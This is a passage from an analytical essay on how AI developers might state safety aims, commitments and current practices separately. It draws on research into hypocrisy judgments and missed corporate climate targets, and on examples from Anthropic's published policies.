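How confidently someone states a view also affects how people judge a later change of course. SPSP's *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?* reports that people who violated a belief seemed more hypocritical if they had expressed it confidently than if they had expressed doubt. The researchers attribute this to surprise. Participants judged someone's change of mind about a moral position less harshly when they knew that person had overheard arguments against that position. A developer may therefore face less anger if it publicly explains why a promise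 is becoming hard to keep, well before revising it, than if it insists the promise is firm until the day it changes.

### What employees expect

Employees see more of a company's conduct than the public does, and they may have joined because of its aims. In *When Aspirational Talk Backfires*, Lauriano, Reinecke and Etter (2022) studied a cosmetics company that had won awards for sustainability and found that its high aims raised its employees' moral expectations. When the company fell short, some employees called it hypocritical and others did not, depending on how they saw its motives and results and whether they judged actions by their consequences or by duty.

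Employees can therefore accuse their company of hypocrisy even when it does more than its rivals. The study was qualitative and covered one company, so it is better evidence of how employees reason than of how many would react this way.

Other research suggests that perceived hypocrisy can lead employees to quit. In a survey of 3,410 employees across several industries, those whose companies put more effort into social responsibility towards outsiders than towards staff saw their employers as more hypocritical, were more emotionally exhausted and were more inclined to leave. In a second dataset, with 1,902 observations, the same imbalance was associated with actual departures. But an employee who feels neglected has a personal grievance, and a missed safety target may not create one.

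These findings probably apply to AI developers better than the experiments on strangers do, since some people choose jobs at these companies because of their safety practices. When Jan Leike complained publicly about his team's computing power, journalists could compare his complaint with OpenAI's specific pledge. Christensen and colleagues would expect such pressure, but it did not save the team, which OpenAI had disbanded. Confidentiality agreements can also prevent staff from applying pressure outside the company.

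### What happened to companies that missed climate targets

In 2020, Finnair's financial statements did not mention the climate target it had set for that year. The airline had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025).

Many other companies did something similar. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. The targets had to run for more than three years and cover most of a company's emissions from its own operations or from the energy it bought. The paper counted a target as "disappeared" if the company had stopped reporting on it before the final results were due and had not yet met it. It excluded companies that had stopped answering the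 survey.

| Outcome | Companies | Share | Issued a press release about the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

The success rate was 88% among companies that reported a final result, but 61% among all those that had set a target. Some of the missing targets may have disappeared for innocent reasons, because companies sometimes replaced them with more ambitious ones. On average, the companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as those that succeeded. But 63% of the companies whose targets for total emissions disappeared would have missed them.

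Jiang and colleagues found that companies that missed their targets faced no significant penalty in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Announcing a target had brought more favorable media coverage and better environmental ratings, but no significant change in share prices. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies still disclosed a target in 2025.

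Jiang and colleagues tested whether the lack of a penalty arose because the pandemic had excused the failures or because investors already knew that a company was behind. Neither explanation accounted for the result. One ratings agency did give lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only 88 failures in the study, a small penalty elsewhere could also have gone undetected. The study's main limits are that companies reported their own progress, and that those with 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others in the survey.

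### The cost of admitting failure

The three companies whose failures made the news, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted them in their own reports. Around the time of the coverage, Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected and FedEx's about 4.2% worse. Both companies then received shareholder proposals on the environment. Two cases cannot show that the news caused the shares to underperform, but they suggest that audiences may react once they learn of a failure.

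Researchers found sustainability reports for 78 companies that had failed to meet their commitments, and 26 of those companies acknowledged the failure. Three of the 26 received media coverage, compared with none of the 52 that kept quiet. If coverage typically cost a company 5% of its value, admitting failure would have an expected cost of about 0.6%, or $58 million for a company worth $10 billion, while keeping quiet would cost nothing.

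In the experiments on honest hypocrites, people always learned about the bad behaviour, which may explain why that finding looks like the opposite of this one. Suppose admitting a failure damages a company's reputation by *a*, and being exposed after keeping quiet damages it by *e*. If outsiders find out with probability *q*, a company that cares only about its reputation will admit the failure when *a* is less than *q* × *e*. If exposure does three times as much damage as admission, the company will admit the failure only when *q* is above one-third. For the climate targets, *q* was close to zero, so a company could expect to gain by keeping quiet.

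AI companies' missed aims may be even easier to hide than missed climate targets. Many safety aims lack the deadline and number that an emissions target has, and developers often revise their policies without announcing it. But few developers have published frameworks, and journalists watch them closely. Outsiders are therefore probably more likely to notice a broken AI promise than a missed climate target when the evidence is public, and less likely when it is on the company's servers. Embedded evaluators, leaks and whistleblower protections all raise *q*.

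Disclosure laws may not be enough to make companies keep their promises. In countries with mandatory environmental disclosure, companies were less likely to achieve their targets, mainly because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may lose less by dropping a target than by missing it, or that companies elsewhere report their successes less reliably. In countries with a freer press, fewer targets failed and fewer disappeared. The countries differ in many other ways, so these comparisons do not show what a new law would do. They do give California a reason to watch whether AI developers remove promises from their frameworks before the promises fall due.

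### Evidence from AI companies themselves

None of these experiments and case studies measured how people react to an AI company's safety promises. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) analysed 424 articles on OpenAI's website from December 2015 to July 2025, but not how audiences responded to them. Mentions of "safe" and related words rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, the year OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team. Only 16 articles used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

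Brunsson's theory would explain that contrast as talk making up for missing action. But the figures are totals, so they would also rise if OpenAI published more overall, or if it did more safety work and wrote about it. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to know OpenAI's annual spending on safety.

Unlike the people in the experiments, regulators can demand documents and impose penalties whether or not a company seems hypocritical. But they may still give too much credit for an announcement. The agencies that rate companies' environmental records had access to far more information than ordinary readers, yet they raised scores when companies set targets and mostly did not lower them when companies missed those targets. The people who compile an AI safety index could make the same mistake if they gave a developer points for publishing a framework and never checked what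 the developer did afterward.

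## How to state aims, commitments and practice separately

People who rate AI companies would be less likely to reward an unmet aim if developers' documents made clear which sentences were aims. Developers can do much of this by choosing what to call each statement, which verbs to use and which details to attach. Each option has a drawback, and evidence supports only some of these choices.

Suppose the imaginary developer publishes this paragraph about its model weights:

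> "Security is central to our mission. Weights this powerful must be safe from the most capable attackers, including foreign governments, and we are committed to leading the industry towards that goal. We support strong legislation on AI security. Our weights are protected against criminal groups, and we will keep investing as threats evolve."

Most readers would misunderstand the developer's position in three ways. Keeping its weights safe from governments is only its ideal, but the word "committed" in the same sentence makes it sound like a promise, so readers would think the developer is already doing it. They would also think the law it supports would make its rivals do the same, when it would only make companies publish a plan. And they would think its protection against criminals is finished, when a fifth of its servers lack it. The developer's one promise about the future is to keep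 investing, which it could honour with a very small budget.

### Labels and verbs

The developer should label each statement as an ideal, a recommendation, a commitment or a current practice, and split any sentence that needs two labels. It should also use "will" only for promises and "aim" only for goals. Companies often mix the two. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and values that the company wants its Claude models to have. Its list of obligations to Claude opens with "We will", but in several items the company promises only to try or to aim. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of old Roadmap goals, includes one in which the company wrote that it "will establish" a new method of attacking its own safeguards, but expressed only moderate confidence that it would succeed. Stating the confidence level is useful to readers, but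 "aim to establish" would have matched it better.

Statements about current practice need a date. "We protect our servers" sounds like a standing promise, while "On 31 March, 80% of our servers had this protection" stays true even if the figure later changes. Readers also need to know when a description has gone out of date. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises either to keep to the safeguards it describes in its Risk Reports or to report noteworthy departures from them, so it can replace a safeguard without breaking its promise if it reports the change.

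If a developer has to list its commitments separately, readers can at least see how few it has made. But labels cannot bind anyone, and a company could use them to downgrade an awkward promise to an aim. Mowshowitz raised a similar objection in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complaining that Anthropic distinguishes "public goals" from commitments when, in his view, its commitments do not bind it either.

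The case for labels rests on argument rather than experiment. A developer could test them cheaply by showing the vague paragraph to 100 outsiders and a labelled version to another 100, then asking both groups whether every server is protected.

Clear promises carry more legal risk, so a developer that follows these rules will probably make fewer of them. But labels also offer some legal protection, because a missed aim is harder to call a false statement if the company plainly described it as an aim, and a dated figure stays true when circumstances change. The vague paragraph is riskier than it looks, because its claim about criminal groups is already untrue.

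### What to attach to a promise

Each promise should have a date, an owner, evidence and a consequence. Wang and colleagues recommend that a commitment state its goal and what evidence would be enough to show that the company had met it. They had to write their own tests for the White House commitments because the wording was vague. Critics could easily check OpenAI's promise to appoint another director within a year, but they are still arguing about its pledge of computing power. Precise promises are easier for outsiders to check, but this evidence does not show that companies keep them more often.

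Anthropic set a deadline and a test for its goal of matching or outdoing outside bug hunters at finding weaknesses in its safeguards. In October 2026, it reported that an automated system had beaten the best human submission in 23 of 24 comparisons and matched it in the other. The result is impressive and came almost three months early. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and beating the best submission on each question does not prove that the system found everything the bug hunters found collectively. Readers would have less reason to question the result if Anthropic had named an outside judge when it set the goal.

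The owner of a commitment should be a post rather than a person, since people leave. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who must ensure the policy has enough resources and respond to reports that staff have broken it. An owner gives employees someone to press, though the officer may be blamed for a budget that the chief executive cut. The argument for naming an owner is common sense, and none of the research on AI commitments has tested it.

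Companies are most likely to leave out the consequence of missing a commitment. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic says that falling short of its Roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on it, which leaves the penalty to public opinion. The imaginary developer could do better by promising to remove its weights from any server still unprotected after the deadline. This would directly reduce the danger. If all the servers do equal work, the developer would also lose a fifth of its capacity to run the model. The prospect of that loss would give its managers a strong reason to finish on time, but also a reason to choose a comfortable deadline.

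### The statement rewritten

| Label | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Ideal | "Weights this powerful should be safe from foreign intelligence services. We do not yet know how to achieve this and do not promise it." |
| Recommendation | "We ask lawmakers to make every developer publish a security plan. This law would not stop a foreign intelligence service. We support it because we think it can pass this year." |
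| Commitment | "By 30 June, we will protect every server that holds our weights against criminal groups. Our head of security is responsible. An outside auditor will publish the share of protected servers each quarter. From 1 July, we will keep no weights on an unprotected server." |
| Current practice | "On 31 March, 80% of these servers had the protection. The other 20% did not." |
| Goal, not a promise | "We aim to build and test a small system that could resist a foreign intelligence service by the end of next year. We have moderate confidence that we can." |

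The new version is longer and much less flattering. Thieves could also learn from it that some servers are weak, but a capable thief would probably assume this anyway, and the figure would not help them find those servers. If the security team still thinks publishing the figure is dangerous, the developer can give it to a regulator in confidence and tell the public only that the work is unfinished.

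Companies can often publish a total without helping attackers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Because the issues were already fixed, the number did not show attackers a way in. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) even has a section on the limitations of how the company monitors its staff's use of its models. Wang and colleagues think that most companies could disclose more without harming their security or profits, though they did not measure this.

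### Who can check each statement

| Statement | A journalist can check | A regulator can check | An employee can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Whether executives describe the same danger in interviews and testimony | Whether board papers describe the same danger | Whether leaders say the same thing to staff |
| Recommendation | What the bill requires and what the developer told the committee | Whether its lobbyists asked officials for something weaker | Whether internal drafts match the public request |
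| Commitment | Whether the auditor's figures appeared on time and reached 100% | The audit, the budget and the list of servers | Whether the project has enough staff to finish |
| Current practice | Only the published figure | The servers themselves | The servers they work on |

Many officials lack the legal powers needed to act as the regulator's column describes. In California, the attorney general can enforce the promise most easily if it is in the developer's official safety framework, so the developer should state which document each commitment is in.

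Employees see the most, but they need a breach specific enough to report. An engineer can point to a server that still holds unprotected weights on 1 July, but can't show that a company has failed to make security "central to our mission". Employees also need a safe way to report the breach. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and promises to protect them from retaliation. It updates its board on the reports every quarter. All full-time staff can read the unredacted Roadmap, so they can compare the public goals with the complete ones.

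Journalists depend on what companies publish and how easy it is to find. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic might have abandoned a promise about ASL-4, its next safety level. The outlet later added a clarification. Anthropic's version history did not highlight the change, but a marked-up file linked from the same page discussed it. A line about the change in the version history would have prevented both the charge of acting quietly and the need for a clarification.

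### Changes and missed goals

Whenever a developer revises its commitments, it should publish the old and new wording and say whether each material change strengthens or weakens the commitment. This rule has the best evidence of all these rules, because Zhu found that companies clearly identified only about a third of their changes. Zhu also found nine files that companies had replaced with altered text at the same web address or under the same version number, so two people could have different policies with the same name. A developer can prevent this by giving every version its own number and keeping the old ones online.

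If a changelog has a column for the direction of each change, the company has to decide whether it has tightened or loosened a promise. In July 2026, Anthropic announced that it had "clarified the language" of a goal to keep Claude's public constitution up to date. The goal had been to publish changes within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when Anthropic deploys a model trained on the updated constitution. If it revised the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 April, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 June. Anthropic would probably have had to record this change as a loosening, although the new wording may be what it had always meant, and it did publish both versions.

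A full list of changes to a company's commitments takes work, but staff can reduce that work by starting from a marked-up copy and noting whether each edit strengthens or weakens a commitment. The company can't avoid the embarrassment of giving critics a list of every promise it weakened.

Developers should also report missed goals as missed. Anthropic's archive is unusually detailed, but its headings make the results look better than its explanations do. The company moved the deadline for one security project from 15 May to 30 September. It announced the delay ten days before the original deadline and said it had moved the staff to more urgent security work. It later marked the project "completed", although it had not focused on the physical security controls it originally planned to simulate. It retired another goal 18 days after the target date, admitting that it had tested its arguments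 about Claude's alignment "not as extensively as we had intended". It had also stopped routinely checking samples of its training data against the constitution, because the checks found nothing that its existing reviews had missed.

These explanations are reasonable, and few companies publish anything similar. But someone who read only the headings would see no failures. Anthropic could fix this by grading each goal as met, partly met, missed or withdrawn, based on how the goal was worded on its deadline.

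This rule mainly disadvantages honest companies. As with the missed climate targets, a company that admits a failure may attract press coverage that a silent company avoids, though the hypocrisy experiments suggest that people may forgive a company that admits it. A company that wants its rivals to report their failures too has a good reason to ask lawmakers to make reporting mandatory.

### Stating the danger beside a modest request

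A developer that asks lawmakers for little should say in the same document how serious it thinks the danger is and what its request would not achieve. The imaginary developer does this with the sentence "This law would not stop a foreign intelligence service."

A dispute in October 2026 shows what can happen without such a sentence. A draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress leaked. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the bill would have overridden a good deal of state law, and he was not sure that passing it would be better than passing nothing. Nathan Calvin also objected that it seemed to make it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous system, and he included the bill in a list of reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic was. Amodei replied with his own list of decisions in which the company had given something up, such as supporting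 SB 53 and delaying a model called Mythos.

Neither list could show whether Anthropic thought the draft was adequate. Mathur reported that on 30 November Amodei publicly called for regulators who could block the release, or even the training, of models with unacceptable risks. The draft may have been a compromise, or Anthropic may have changed its mind. Congress would have known which if Anthropic had attached a covering note on the draft's weaknesses.

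In the same November essay, Amodei wrote that the public was entitled to know Anthropic's thinking, its actions and its policy recommendations, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*. The first two correspond roughly to its ideal and its practice, but the list leaves out its commitments. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its progress. The delay is costly, but it does not commit Anthropic to delaying later models.

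Some advocates fear that officials will stop listening to anyone who sounds alarmed, but the evidence is mostly anecdotal, and Anthropic's recent experience suggests otherwise. Amodei and other executives signed the White House Accord about two weeks after his public warning in September 2026. However, officials can hardly ignore a company that builds some of the most powerful models. A small charity might lose its next meeting after a similar warning, so it has more reason to explain its views carefully and in writing.

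A more serious objection is that a low commitment may become the norm once a company publishes it. If the imaginary developer promises to stop only criminals, lawmakers may copy that standard, and rivals that planned to do more may lower their plans. Separating the levels could make this worse, because a clear low standard is easier to copy than a vague high one. The worry has some basis, since laws in California, New York and the EU already build on companies' own frameworks.

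The developer can reduce this danger by stating its ideal next to its commitment and giving the commitment an expiry date. For example, it might commit to protection from criminals as a minimum until the end of next year, when it will either adopt a stricter standard or explain publicly why it has not. Lawmakers who prefer rules that companies can already meet may still choose the lower standard, but the developer will have told them in the same document that it is not enough.

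### The admission in Claude's constitution

On page 76 of its 84-page constitution, Anthropic writes that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI quite differently, with more caution, less commercial pressure and closer attention to the moral status of AI systems, meaning whether their interests matter for their own sake. The company describes its strategy as a bet that it is better to take part in AI development than to abstain. It attributes some of its shortcomings to a "non-ideal environment" of competition, limited time and resources, and immature science, but takes full responsibility for its actions. It also apologises to Claude for any unnecessary harm it is causing, if Claude can be wronged.

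The best argument for the passage is that Anthropic included it despite commercial reasons to leave it out. It tells customers and legislators that the company does not regard its own approach as the one an ideal developer would take. In the same part of the document, Anthropic also separates promises from hopes fairly well. It has committed to preserving the weights of released models for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It says it is working towards a future in which people treat AI systems with appropriate care, but writes, "We cannot promise this future to Claude."

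Critics could answer that the passage makes the practice easier to excuse. By comparing itself with a wiser civilisation, Anthropic spreads the blame across everyone, although it is one of the companies creating the competition it describes. Four pages later, it uses the phrase "non-ideal environment" again as a reason for limiting change. It says it might change its approach if Claude came to disagree with its strategy, but would have to weigh this against its commercial strategy and its position in that environment. Anthropic also chose to delay for six weeks in November even though its main rivals were only months apart, which suggests that competition left it some room for more caution.

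The admission is good evidence of what Anthropic believes, but it should not earn the company any credit for its practice. Readers are still better off with the passage, because without it they would know less and Anthropic would develop AI just as fast. The admission becomes an excuse if the company uses it to answer a specific complaint, such as by replying that the world is not ideal when someone asks why it tested a model for only a few weeks.

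The passage is also too general to show how large the gap is, because it doesn't say which decisions Anthropic would have made differently. And a legislator is unlikely to reach page 76 of a document written largely for an AI model. The company could repeat the admission in its testimony and Risk Reports, and say which decision each pressure affected. It might write, "If no competitor had been close behind, we would have tested this model for another three months." Lawmakers would then have some idea of how much extra testing they could get by imposing the same rule on every developer.
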